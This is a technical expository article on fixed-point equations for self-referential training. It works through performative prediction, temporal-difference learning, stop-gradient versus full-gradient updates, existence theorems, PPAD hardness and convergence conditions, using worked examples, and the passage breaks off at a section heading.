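# Fixed-point equations for training procedures: what learning converges to when its objective depends on the current model

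## What does it mean for a training target to depend on the model being trained?

A fixed-point equation for a training procedure describes the state in which further training would leave the model unchanged, when the model helps produce its own training data. Most machine learning doesn't need such an equation. A designer collects a fixed set of data, chooses a measure of error and runs an algorithm that adjusts the model until the error is about as small as it will go. Some procedures, however, feed the model's own answers, the effects of those answers or the model's own judgements back into training. The training target then changes whenever the model changes, so minimizing the error is no longer enough to determine where training ends.

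Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, has long used training targets that depend on the current model. So do some proposals in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, because they involve training a model on answers that people could not have produced without that model's help. The mathematics is largely the same in both fields, and it is easiest to understand by comparison with training on a fixed target.

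### Training on fixed data

A model is a function with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters, written together as θ. In supervised learning the designer has examples z, each an input paired with the correct label, drawn from a fixed distribution D. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on one example, and the average over D is the quantity to minimise:

L(θ) = E_{z∼D} ℓ(z; θ)

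Gradient descent lowers the loss L(θ) in small steps. At each step, it computes the gradient ∇L(θ), which points in the direction of steepest increase, and moves the parameters θ the opposite way: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ), where η is the step size.

A minimum of the loss is a θ whose loss is no higher than that of any other θ. Its location depends on the data, the loss function and the family of models, not on the algorithm or the starting point. The gradient is zero at a minimum, but it is also zero at maxima and saddle points. Large networks rarely reach an exact minimum, but the loss still ranks any two models, because both are evaluated on the same examples and the one with the lower average error fits better. If the targets depend on the model, this ranking becomes unreliable, because a lower loss may reflect either a better fit or easier targets.

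### Labels, data and rewards

The current model, meaning the model as it stands at a given step of training, can enter its own objective by three routes.

- **It produces the labels.** In iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed, a person answers a hard question by putting subquestions to copies of the model, and the model then trains on the person's answer.
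- **It shapes the data.** A bank charges high interest to applicants whom its model rates as risky, the high interest pushes some of them into default, and the next model trains on those defaults, an example from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*.
- **It gives the reward.** A language model grades its own attempts at a task and training makes the highly graded attempts more likely, a form of the "reinforcement learning from self reward" that gives *RLSR* (2025) its name.

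If an older, frozen model writes the labels once, they are a fixed dataset like any other, and the objective is not self-referential. A target can move without depending on the model being trained. The habits of a bank's customers, for example, may change for reasons unrelated to the bank's model, and no equation in θ will describe where that leads. Perdomo and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the same model, deployed at two different times, produces the same distribution of data. Most of the theory needs this assumption in some form. It means that a fixed rule maps each model to its target, so the target changes during training only because the model does.

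### The two-slot loss and its fixed points

The loss now takes two arguments, because the model is both scored against the targets and involved in producing them. Let L(θ', θ) be the loss of a model θ' measured against targets produced with the help of model θ. In the bank's case, θ is the model that set last year's interest rates, and θ' is a candidate to replace it, scored on the defaults that followed. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) writes this as the risk of one model on the distribution that another induces. *TD Convergence* (Asadi, Sabach and colleagues, 2023) uses an equivalent function H(θ, w) for reinforcement learning, where the first argument is the source of the targets and the second is the model being adjusted.

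With θ held still, L(θ', θ) is an ordinary loss in θ' and has ordinary minima. A fixed point is a model that is already such a minimum for the targets it produces:

θ* ∈ argmin_{θ'} L(θ', θ*)

Here "argmin" is the set of all θ' that minimize the loss. The unknown θ* appears on both sides, so we have to solve for it rather than compute it directly from the right-hand side. If a model satisfies the equation, retraining it on targets made with that same model cannot lower the loss.

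Verifying the condition in full means comparing θ* with every rival θ', and for a neural network nobody can do that. A weaker condition asks only that the loss be flat in its first slot at the point in question:

∇₁L(θ*, θ*) = 0

The subscript 1 means that the derivative is taken with respect to the first argument alone, with the targets held constant. Asadi and colleagues show that any point to which their algorithms converge must have this property. Every fixed point also has it, provided the loss is smooth and θ* is not on the edge of the permitted range. But a point can have this property without being a fixed point. For example, if L(θ', θ) = −½(θ' − θ)², the first-slot gradient vanishes whenever θ' = θ, so every model meets the condition. None is a fixed point, because each maximizes the loss against its own target instead of minimizing it. If the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped)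 in its first slot, points where this gradient vanishes are minima, and the two conditions are equivalent. A neural network's loss need not be convex in its parameters, so a claim that training has reached a "fixed point" of a large model usually rests on the weaker condition.

### A linear example

The smallest useful case has a single parameter and a target that is a straight-line function of it:

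L(θ', θ) = ½(θ' − (aθ + b))²

For any given θ, the best reply is θ' = aθ + b. A fixed point must be its own best reply, so θ* = aθ* + b, which gives θ* = b/(1 − a) when a is not 1. If a = 0.5 and b = 1, then θ* = 2. A model at 2 already matches the target it produces, since 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. A model at 4 is not at a fixed point because it produces the target 3.

When a = 1, the equation reduces to b = 0. If b is nonzero, there is no solution, because the target always differs from the model by b. If b is 0, every θ is a solution, because the target is a copy of the model.

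The linear example describes a simple case of temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method for estimating how much reward will follow from a given state. Suppose there is only one state, each step gives a reward r, and rewards are discounted by a factor γ for each step further off. The method trains the estimate θ towards r + γθ, the reward just received plus the discounted value the model itself predicts for the rest, so a = γ and b = r. For r = 1 and γ = 0.5, the true value is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, which is also the fixed point. If r = 1 and there is no discounting (γ = 1, outside the usual setting), the rewards have no finite total and no θ solves the equation. If r = 0 and γ = 1, the true value is 0, but any estimate solves the equation, even 700. A solution is always consistent with itself, but whether it is correct depends on what b contributes from outside the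 model, which is nothing in this last case.

### Minimising L(θ, θ) is a different problem

Putting the same model into both slots gives a single-variable function, L(θ, θ), that can be minimised directly. This is sometimes the objective a designer wants, but its minimum need not be a fixed point. Kehrenberg and colleagues picture the two-slot loss as a landscape over all pairs of models, with L(θ, θ) as the height along the diagonal. At a fixed point, the loss can't be lowered by changing the first slot while the second is held fixed, whereas at a minimum of L(θ, θ) it can't be lowered by moving along the diagonal, which changes both slots together. The slope along the diagonal is ∇₁L + ∇₂L, where ∇₂ accounts for the model's effect on its own targets, but the first-order condition for a fixed point sets only ∇₁L to zero.

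In the linear example, minimising L(θ, θ) and finding a fixed point give the same answer except when a = 1 and b ≠ 0. Here L(θ, θ) = ½((1 − a)θ − b)², and for a ≠ 1 its minimum is at the fixed point, b/(1 − a). The two agree because the model can match its target exactly, which brings the squared error to zero, its lowest possible value. When a = 1 and b ≠ 0, L(θ, θ) is the constant ½b², so every θ minimises it but none is a fixed point.

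When the targets contain noise, the fixed point and the minimizer of L(θ, θ) differ in a more ordinary way. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The input x is +1 or −1, the model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θx, and the true probability is ½ + μx + εθx, where ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. With squared error as the loss, the fixed point is μ/(1 − ε), while L(θ, θ) is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, the fixed point is about 0.27 and the minimizer is 0.4.

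At the fixed point the forecast equals the true probability, about 0.77 for x = +1. At θ = 0.4 the model forecasts 0.9 when the true probability is 0.8, yet its average squared error is lower, 0.170 against 0.179, because a more extreme forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Minimising L(θ, θ) takes into account this effect of the forecast on the coin, whereas the fixed-point equation requires the forecast to be the best one with the coin's probability held fixed.

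### Three ways to update the model

Training algorithms differ in how they treat the second slot, and three pure forms cover most of what follows.

*Full retraining* holds the targets fixed, trains to the optimum, then recomputes the targets and repeats. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimisation. A *stop-gradient step* computes the targets from the current model, takes one gradient step while treating them as constants, then recomputes them. A *full-gradient step* is also a single gradient step, but the gradient includes the model's influence on its targets, so repeating it is gradient descent on L(θ, θ).

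| Update rule | Formula | Where it can come to rest | One step from θ = 4, with a = 0.5, b = 1, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | θₜ₊₁ ∈ argmin_{θ'} L(θ', θₜ) | Fixed points | 3 |
| Stop-gradient step | θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇₁L(θₜ, θₜ) | Points where ∇₁L(θ, θ) = 0 | 3.9 |
| Full-gradient step | θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(∇₁L + ∇₂L)(θₜ, θₜ) | Flat points of L(θ, θ) | 3.95 |

All three head towards 2 in this instance; for other values of a they can behave very differently.

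The name "stop-gradient" comes from programming. Neural network software computes derivatives automatically, and a stop-gradient instruction makes it pass a value through unchanged but treat the derivative as zero. Treutlein and Hudson point out in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that no mathematical function does both, so the symbol is a convention about how to differentiate. *Advanced Automatic Differentiation in JAX*, a tutorial by Mikulik and Hessel for one such software library, works through a temporal-difference update with three parameters. For the same squared error, the computed gradient is (−2.4, −4.8, 2.4) with the instruction and (2.4, −2.4, 2.4) without it, so the two versions push the first parameter in opposite directions. Mikulik and Hessel also note that the temporal-difference update "is not the gradient of any loss function", so it lacks the single quantity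 that ordinary training steadily reduces.

Many training procedures fall between full retraining and the stop-gradient step. Asadi and colleagues describe this range by K, the number of gradient steps an algorithm takes before it refreshes the targets. K = 1 gives the original temporal-difference method, and at the other extreme each round minimises the objective exactly. Deep reinforcement learning commonly keeps a copy of the network frozen for a while and uses this copy, the target network, to compute targets. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a smoother variant in which the copy is a running average of past parameters, keeping about 99.9 per cent of its old value at each step. These methods change how fast the second slot follows the first, but they don't change the fixed-point equation.

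Training can take the stop-gradient step without anyone writing a stop-gradient instruction. When labels arrive as recorded data, from a human expert or from a bank's customers, the software cannot differentiate through whatever produced them. Treutlein and Hudson point out that when a model issues probability forecasts and trains on sampled outcomes, its average update holds the outcome probabilities constant, even though the forecasts influence them. Getting the full gradient takes deliberate effort, such as estimating how outcomes respond to forecasts. Under full retraining, the designer also optimises against targets that have already been collected. So when a model affects its targets through people or the outside world, the fixed-point equation is the natural first guess about where training settles, and a designer would have to optimise L(θ, θ) deliberately.

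### Reinforcement learning with a fixed reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning sits on the border. The model is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and it learns from episodes that it generates by acting. So its data depend on its parameters, just as the bank's data do. But if the designer fixes the reward R(τ) for each possible episode τ, and the environment's rules stay the same, then every policy has one expected reward,

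J(θ) = E_{τ∼π_θ} R(τ),

where π_θ is the policy with parameters θ. J is a function of θ alone. It ranks all policies on one scale, and the aim is to maximise it, however much the episodes change along the way.

The code for such training can hide the fact that the self-reference is in the method of estimating the gradient and not in the goal. *Part 3* of OpenAI's introductory course, on policy optimisation, shows a typical program that minimises a "loss" computed from the latest batch of episodes, and warns that this is not a loss in the usual sense. In two-slot form it is L(θ', θ) = −E_{τ∼π_θ}[R(τ) log π_θ'(τ)], where policy θ gathers the episodes and the loss is lower when θ' assigns high probability to the high-reward ones. At θ' = θ its first-slot gradient equals −∇J(θ), so a stop-gradient step on this expression is a gradient ascent step on expected reward. After that step the equality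 no longer holds in general, and OpenAI cautions that the loss on a given batch can be driven towards minus infinity while the policy's performance collapses.

Fixed-reward and self-referential training overlap. Perdomo and colleagues remark that any problem in which predictions change outcomes can be recast as reinforcement learning, where the actions are the models one might deploy and the reward is low loss on the resulting data. This amounts to choosing θ to minimise L(θ, θ). Conversely, an algorithm with a fixed reward may contain a self-referential component. Deep Q-learning trains a network to estimate the value of each action, using targets computed with an earlier copy of that network. Bista's *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this moving approximator as the method's central difficulty. If the current model supplies the reward itself, expected reward takes a second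 argument and becomes J(θ', θ), the reward of policy θ' as graded by model θ. Two policies that grade themselves may then both score highly without a common scale for comparing them.

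## Does the fixed-point equation have a solution, and is there only one?

Full retraining maps a model θ to G(θ), the set of models that best fit the targets θ produces, so the fixed-point equation is θ* ∈ G(θ*). Whether it has a solution depends on the properties of G and on the space of permitted models. Three theorems from the first half of the twentieth century cover most cases.

### Three maps on a single number

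Suppose a model outputs one number p between 0 and 1, and a fixed rule T maps p to the next target. Suppose also that the model can match any target exactly. Full retraining then replaces p with T(p).

The first rule returns a target of 1 when p is below ½ and 0 otherwise. A navigation app that splits its drivers between two identical roads could produce this rule, with p as the share it sends north. The best advice for the next driver is to take the less crowded road, so the target is 1 (north) when fewer than half the drivers go north and 0 (south) when more than half do. At an even split the roads are equally fast, and the app picks south. A fixed point would have to be 0 or 1, since those are the only targets, but the target for 0 is 1 and the target for 1 is 0. The rule therefore has no fixed point, and repeated retraining sends all the drivers north, then all of them south, then north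 again.

The rule T(p) = 1 − p has exactly one fixed point, ½, but retraining reaches it only if it starts there. From 0.3, retraining alternates between 0.7 and 0.3.

The third rule is T(p) = 3p² − 2p³. It describes a model that answers "yes" to a question with probability p and then trains on the majority vote among three of its own answers, since three independent answers contain at least two yeses with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). Setting T(p) = p gives p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) = 0, so the fixed points are 0, ½ and 1. Near ½, each round multiplies the distance from ½ by about 1.5. A model that starts at 0.51 moves to 0.515, then to about 0.522, and reaches 0.999 after twelve rounds. A model that starts at 0.49 falls to 0.001 in the same time. All three values solve the equation, but retraining moves the model away from ½ after even the slightest disturbance, and the starting point determines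 whether it approaches 0 or 1.

### What Banach, Brouwer and Kakutani proved

A map is a contraction if there is a number c below 1 such that the map multiplies the distance between any two points by at most c. By Stefan Banach's 1922 theorem, a contraction on a complete space (one without missing points, such as the real line or a closed interval) has exactly one fixed point. Applying the map repeatedly converges to it from any starting point, and each step multiplies the remaining distance by at most c. In the linear example from earlier, θ ↦ aθ + b is a contraction when a is strictly between −1 and 1.

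The same c has to work for every pair of points. On the numbers from 1 upwards, the map x ↦ x + 1/x brings any two points closer together, but by a proportion that shrinks towards zero as x grows, and it has no fixed point because x + 1/x is always larger than x. A map can also have a unique fixed point without being a contraction. For example, p ↦ 1 − p preserves all distances and has only one fixed point. For predictions that change outcomes, Perdomo and colleagues assume that the data respond weakly enough to the model for Banach's theorem to apply.

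By L. E. J. Brouwer's theorem of 1911, any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself has at least one fixed point. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. On the interval from 0 to 1, the theorem holds because T(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, so if it varies continuously it must be zero somewhere. The navigation rule has no fixed point, which is possible because it jumps at ½. The theorem does not establish how many solutions there are or how to find them.

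The boundedness condition matters too. The linear example with target θ + 1 has a continuous map but no solution. If the designer restricts θ to values between −10 and 10, a fixed point appears at θ = 10, because 10 is the closest permitted value to the target 11. The model still misses its target by 1 there, and this fixed point exists only because the designer set the limit at 10.

In 1941, Shizuo Kakutani extended Brouwer's theorem to maps that return a set of points, as retraining does when several models fit equally well. His theorem guarantees a fixed point if the set G(θ) is non-empty and convex for every θ and G has a closed graph. A closed graph means that if a sequence of models approaches θ, and their best fits approach some θ', then θ' is a best fit for θ.

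Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point in the navigation example if we keep all the best replies when there is a tie. If the travel time on each road equals its share of the traffic, a driver whom the app sends north with probability p' takes p'p + (1 − p')(1 − p) on average. At p = ½ this equals ½ for every p', so the set of best replies is the whole interval from 0 to 1, which contains ½. The example had no fixed point only because the software broke the tie. Perdomo and colleagues also pick an arbitrary minimiser when there are several, and in this example that choice removes the solution.

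### Where neural networks break the conditions

All three theorems require G(θ) to be nonempty, but a neural network may have no best fit. *Deep ReLU Networks Can Fail the Best Approximation Property* (Kassing, 2026) constructs a continuous target for which a network with two hidden layers and eleven parameters has no best fit. (A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise.) The error keeps falling as the network makes a certain ramp steeper, but the ramp's limit is a jump, which no network of this kind can represent. For one family of ramps with steepness t, the error exceeds the jump's error by 25/(8t) + 19M/(12t²), where M is a constant that depends on the target, so a steeper ramp is always better and the weights grow without bound.

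Real training uses a finite dataset, where a best fit is more likely to exist but can still be missing. Kassing reports that ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output always have a best fit to finite data, while a network with the smooth tanh activation and one neuron per layer can lack one with just three data points. Putting a common bound on the parameters prevents this. According to *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces* (2020), the functions that a fixed architecture can express then form a closed set, so there is no function that the networks can approach but not express. As with θ + 1, however, the choice of bound may then determine the solution.

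Bounding the weights does not make the best fit continuous in the targets. One example is the single-neuron network f(x) = max(0, wx), trained with squared error on the inputs 1 and −1. A positive w can fit the target at 1 but gives 0 at −1, and a negative w does the reverse, so the best w fits the larger target. If the targets are 1.01 at x = 1 and 1 at x = −1, the best w is 1.01. Swapping them changes each target by only 0.01 but moves the best w to −1.01, a change of 2.02.

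Now suppose the model slightly influences its own targets, so that the target at each input is 1 − 0.1f(x). If w is positive, the target at 1 drops below 1 while the target at −1 stays at 1, and the best fit is w = −1. If w is negative, the best fit is w = 1. If w is 0, both targets are 1, and the best fits are 1 and −1. So no value of w is a fixed point, even though the targets depend continuously on the model. The same argument works with any smaller positive number in place of 0.1.

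Gradient training can still come to rest here. Small stop-gradient steps from w = 0.5 settle at about 0.909, where the output at x = 1 equals its own target. That point meets the weaker, first-order condition but is not a full fixed point, because w = −1 fits the same targets better (squared error 0.83 against 1). When the loss is smooth and the permitted parameters form a closed, bounded, convex set, Brouwer's theorem guarantees a resting point of this weaker kind, possibly on the boundary. The theorem applies because one stop-gradient step followed by a move back to the nearest permitted parameters is a continuous map, even if full retraining isn't.

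Networks typically have jumps of this sort. *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces* credits Kainen and colleagues with a 1999 proof that, for a fixed architecture, no rule for choosing a best fit is continuous across all targets. *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima* (2022) similarly shows that, for a broad class of networks, either some target has no best fit or every rule for choosing one jumps somewhere. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) treats a continuous choice as desirable because similar problems would then yield similar networks, but finds that network classes typically don't allow one. These results cover every possible target function, whereas retraining only uses targets that some model in the family produces, and those may all lie away from the jumps. The results remove Brouwer's guarantee of a fixed point for full retraining,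 but they don't prove that any given procedure lacks one.

Uniqueness fails because exchanging two hidden neurons, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the function that the network computes. If the targets depend only on that function, exchanging two different neurons at a fixed point gives another fixed point, so full retraining cannot be a contraction in the parameters. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore measure distance between predictions. They prove that retraining converges to a single set of predictions if the loss is strongly convex in the predictions, the data depend weakly enough on them, and the set of functions available to the model is convex. If the last condition fails, they guarantee only convergence to a small neighbourhood of a stable classifier.

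A network of fixed size usually fails that last condition, because the set of functions it can represent is not convex. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (2018) distinguishes this from the more familiar non-convexity of the loss. In the one-neuron network, for example, the average of the functions for w = 1 and w = −1 is |x|/2, which no single value of w can produce. The theorem of Mofakhami and colleagues does not apply to the example without a fixed point, because it requires the data distributions of any two models to cover the same outcomes, and the example's targets are exact numbers that shift with the model.

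### Mixtures of models

Kakutani's convexity condition becomes easy to meet if the designer may deploy a mixture, which draws one of several models at random for each query. A mixture's expected loss is the average of its members' losses, so any mixture of best fits is also a best fit. John Nash used this step to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium when players may randomise.

In the one-neuron example, the mixture that uses w = 0.952 half the time and w = −0.952 the other half is a fixed point, provided the targets depend on the average output. That average is about 0.476 at each input, which makes both targets 0.952, and the two networks then fit the targets equally well. Full retraining never returns this mixture because each round returns a single value of w, alternating between 1 and −1. Averaging the parameters doesn't help either, because 0.952 and −0.952 average to 0,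 and a network with w = 0 outputs 0 everywhere.

So an existence proof that relies on mixtures gives little reason to expect a fixed point for a procedure that stores one set of weights. A larger model sometimes makes the mixture unnecessary. For example, a network with two neurons can match both targets and has a fixed point where it outputs 1/1.1, or about 0.909, at each input.

### Self-imitation

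The linear example with a = 1 and b = 0, which every θ solves, is a case of self-imitation: the target is the model's own output. A language model that trains on text sampled from itself is in the same position. Write p_θ for its distribution over texts and use the standard loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the candidate assigns to each sample. The two-slot loss is then

L(θ', θ) = H(p_θ) + KL(p_θ ‖ p_θ'),

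where H(p_θ), the entropy, measures how varied the samples are, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the candidate's distribution is from the one that generated them. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. Since θ' cannot affect the entropy term, θ' = θ is always a best fit. An excellent model satisfies the fixed-point equation and so does one that emits random characters, which means that the equation carries no information about quality.

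A fixed point exists in this case, because the identity map satisfies Brouwer's conditions on any closed, bounded, convex set. The map doesn't satisfy Banach's condition, because it leaves all distances unchanged. In exact arithmetic the parameters stay where they are, and any drift in practice comes from training on finite samples. Minimising L(θ, θ) directly would instead lead to a model that always produces the same text, because the divergence is zero when both arguments are equal and only the entropy is left to minimise.

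Adding a small outside contribution to the training target can give the equation exactly one solution. Suppose a model outputs p and is trained towards (1 − λ)p + λq, where q is a fixed value from outside, such as a frequency in real data. For any λ between 0 and 1, the map is a contraction with factor 1 − λ, and its only fixed point is q. An outside source that doesn't depend on the current model is called an anchor, and in this example it alone determines the solution. Amplification can lack an anchor for individual questions, as when a model answers a question by passing the same question to a copy of itself.

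### How hard is it to find a fixed point?

A solution can exist without being easy to compute. When p is a single number, bisection finds a solution easily. If T is continuous and T(p) is above p at one end of an interval and below p at the other, a fixed point lies between them, and testing the midpoint identifies a half that contains one. Twenty tests narrow the interval to about a millionth of its original length. When p has many dimensions, there is no comparable test for which half to discard.

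Computer scientists usually look for an approximate fixed point, a point that the map moves by no more than some tolerance ε. Such a point can be far from an exact fixed point. For example, with an anchor at q = 0.8 and λ = 0.001, a model at 0 moves by only 0.0008 in a round, although the only fixed point is 0.8 away.

Finding an approximate Brouwer fixed point is PPAD-complete for general continuous maps. Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD ("polynomial parity arguments on directed graphs") in 1994. It contains the problems that reduce efficiently to finding an endpoint in a certain kind of network. The network is enormous and made of one-way links, each node has at most one link in and at most one link out, and a quick rule gives any node's neighbours. Given one node with a link out and none in, the task is to find another endpoint. One must exist because the line that starts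 at the given node has to end somewhere, but following that line may take a number of steps exponential in the size of the problem's description.

A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in the class PPAD and every other problem in the class reduces efficiently to it. A fast method for computing approximate Brouwer fixed points would therefore also give a fast method for computing approximate Nash equilibria in games, which is another PPAD-complete problem. Most computer scientists doubt that such methods exist, but nobody has proved that they don't. They regard PPAD-completeness as weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-completeness.

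Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) apply this result to retraining in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*. They use a number ρ that bounds how much one round of full retraining can stretch the distance between two models. If ρ is below 1, retraining is a contraction, and repeating it converges to a solution. When ρ is just above 1, finding an approximate solution (in the first-order sense) is already PPAD-complete. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on their measure, hard cases exist with ρ no higher than about 1.007.

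The loss in these hard cases is a squared error, and the target is a linear function of the parameters plus a constant. Without limits on the parameters, the fixed-point equation would be a system of linear equations, which a computer solves quickly. The problem is hard because each parameter must stay between 0 and 1, and any combination of parameters might equal 0 or 1 in the solution.

Their more general construction takes a map T whose fixed points are hard to find and sets the target to (1 − λ)x + λT(x), where x is the current model. This has the same form as the anchored rule above, with T(x) in place of the constant q. The new map has the same fixed points as T, but for small λ it is nearly self-imitation, so it hardly stretches distances. However, the tolerance must shrink in proportion to λ. Anagnostides and colleagues also derive a lower bound that does not depend on any unproved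 conjecture. An algorithm that gets information about the map only by submitting models and observing the retrained models needs, in the worst case, a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

These results make a general guarantee of efficient convergence unlikely. Training is an algorithm, and an efficient training procedure that reached an approximate fixed point for every continuous target rule would solve every problem in PPAD efficiently. A designer who expects a procedure to converge therefore needs a reason specific to that procedure, such as a contraction or a strong enough anchor.

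These hardness results concern the worst cases in a family of problems, which the researchers built to encode other hard problems, so they don't show that any particular training run will fail. Targets that come from borrowers, drivers or a model's own answers may have much more structure. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a fixed point in the standard version of strategic classification, where people adjust their features to get a better decision from a classifier. They suspect that it may be easier.

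## When does training reach a fixed point?

Whether training reaches a fixed point depends on the update rule as well as the equation. For example, the linear target aθ + b has the fixed point 1/(1 − a) when b = 1.

### The three update rules on the linear target

If a = −2, the fixed point is 1/3. Full retraining from 0 gives 1, −1, 3, −5 and so on. Each round lands on the opposite side of 1/3, twice as far away as the last. Stop-gradient steps of size η = 0.1 from the same start give 0.1, 0.17, 0.219 and so on, converging to 1/3. The target here moves in the opposite direction to the model, so a small step towards the target narrows the gap between them, while a jump to the target's previous position overshoots the fixed point.

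If a = 2, the fixed point is −1. Full retraining from 0 diverges (1, 3, 7, 15). Stop-gradient steps also diverge, but more slowly (0.1, 0.21, 0.331). They diverge because whenever the model moves toward the target, the target moves away twice as far. The full gradient accounts for the target's movement, so its steps go the other way (−0.1, −0.19, −0.271) and converge to −1.

The general conditions follow from tracking the error e = θ − θ*. When the model is e away from θ*, its target is ae away from θ*, so the gap between the model and its target is (1 − a)e. Full retraining moves the model all the way to its target. A stop-gradient step moves it by a fraction η of the gap. A full-gradient step moves it by η(1 − a) times the gap, because the gradient includes the rate 1 − a at which the gap changes as the model moves.

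| Update rule | Error after one step | Converges when |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | ae | −1 < a < 1 |
| Stop-gradient step | (1 − η(1 − a))e | a < 1 and η < 2/(1 − a) |
| Full-gradient step | (1 − η(1 − a)²)e | a ≠ 1 and η < 2/(1 − a)² |

The full gradient tolerates the widest range of a, but it can be very slow. For a = 0.99 and η = 0.1, halving the error takes about 700 stop-gradient steps or about 69,000 full-gradient steps. In the one-state example of temporal-difference learning, a is the discount factor γ, which is often close to 1. If the targets are noisy, the full gradient may not lead to the fixed point at all, as in the coin example.

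### Many parameters and noisy steps

A real model has many parameters, and each training step uses a random batch of data. The standard way to handle both is the ODE method, which replaces the sequence of small noisy steps with an ordinary differential equation. For stop-gradient training the equation is

dθ/ds = F(θ), where F(θ) = −∇₁L(θ, θ)

and s is the total of the step sizes so far. If the step size is small enough, even a short stretch of s contains many steps. With a step size of 0.00001, for example, the algorithm takes a thousand steps while s increases by 0.01. θ hardly moves in that time, but the random errors largely average out. If the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, such as 1/t, and θ stays bounded, the noisy algorithm ends up where the differential equation does, apart from some exceptional cases. With a constant step size it keeps fluctuating around the solution. In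 the linear example with a = 0.5 and noise of standard deviation 1 in the target, θ fluctuates around the fixed point with a standard deviation of about 0.32 for η = 0.1 and 0.10 for η = 0.01.

Near a fixed point, F(θ) is approximately J(θ − θ*), where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of F at θ*. The components of a small disturbance grow or shrink like e^{λs}, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue of J. If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, the disturbance dies out and the fixed point is stable for small enough steps. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, the fixed point is unstable. If the largest real part is zero, the test is inconclusive.

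The eigenvalues also limit the step size η, which must be below 2|Re λ|/|λ|² for every eigenvalue λ. Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025), in *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this limit is exact for temporal-difference learning with a linear model, provided that some step size makes it converge. An imaginary part makes the parameters spiral around the fixed point and lowers the limit. For example, an eigenvalue of −0.1 allows step sizes up to 20, but the pair −0.1 ± i allows them only up to about 0.2.

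The other two rules, full retraining and stop-gradient steps, have similar tests. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of L in its first slot, and C the matrix of mixed derivatives, which measures how the targets respond to the model. Near the fixed point, one round of full retraining multiplies the error by M = −H⁻¹C, so every eigenvalue of M must have absolute value less than 1 for the error to shrink to zero. The stop-gradient Jacobian is J = −(H + C) = −H(I − M). With one parameter, H is a positive number, and any fixed point that is stable under full retraining is also stable under small stop-gradient steps. With several parameters, this is no longer guaranteed, because H can speed up some directions relative to others.

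We can apply this test to the single-number maps from the previous section. If the model takes small steps towards T(p), the Jacobian is the slope of T, minus 1. For T(p) = 1 − p it is −2, so small steps settle at ½, while full retraining alternates forever. For the majority vote among three answers it is +½ at p = ½ and −1 at 0 and 1, so training moves away from ½ and ends at 0 or 1. The Jacobian describes training only close to a fixed point, so its value at 0 doesn't show that every start below ½ leads there.

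### Temporal-difference learning

The convergence theory is most complete for temporal-difference learning. Give each state s a list of features φ(s), and estimate its value as V_θ(s) = φ(s)·θ. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, the update is

θ ← θ + α(r + γφ(s′)·θ − φ(s)·θ)φ(s)

where α is the step size. The bracket holds the difference between the target and the current estimate. This is a stop-gradient step on half the squared difference, because the update ignores the effect of θ on the target.

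Let T be the operation that turns a set of values V into targets: (TV)(s) is the expected reward from s plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation V = TV. The features usually can't represent the targets exactly, so the best fit is ΠTV_θ, where Π is the projection onto the value functions that the features can express, with squared errors weighted by how often each state occurs in the data. The fixed-point equation is therefore the projected Bellman equation,

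V_θ = ΠTV_θ

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that a linear model converges with probability one if it trains along a single endless run of the process it is evaluating. The proof relies on the data coming from such a run, because each state's weight in the projection is then its long-run frequency. With these weights, averaging over next states cannot increase the weighted size of an error, so T shrinks differences between value functions by at least the factor γ. The projection cannot enlarge them, so ΠT is a contraction and has exactly one fixed point.

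This shows that full retraining converges. For small steps, *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2018) restates the inequality that matters. If g(θ) is the expected update direction, then for the basic method

(θ* − θ)·g(θ) ≥ (1 − γ)‖V_θ* − V_θ‖²

The right-hand side is positive whenever the two value functions differ, so the expected step has a component towards θ*. Small enough steps reduce the distance to θ* on average, even though the update is not the gradient of any function.

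The limit isn't the true value function V unless the features can express it. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy bound the error, and for the basic method the argument is short. The distance from V_θ* to V is at most the distance from V_θ* to ΠV plus the distance from ΠV to V. Since V_θ* = ΠTV_θ* and ΠV = ΠTV, the first of these is at most γ times the distance from V_θ* to V. Rearranging gives

‖V_θ* − V‖ ≤ ‖ΠV − V‖/(1 − γ)

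The error at the fixed point is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the features allow. This factor is 100 when γ = 0.99. The two distances lie along perpendicular directions, so Pythagoras's theorem gives a smaller factor, 1/√(1 − γ²), which is about 7 for the same γ.

### How temporal-difference learning diverges

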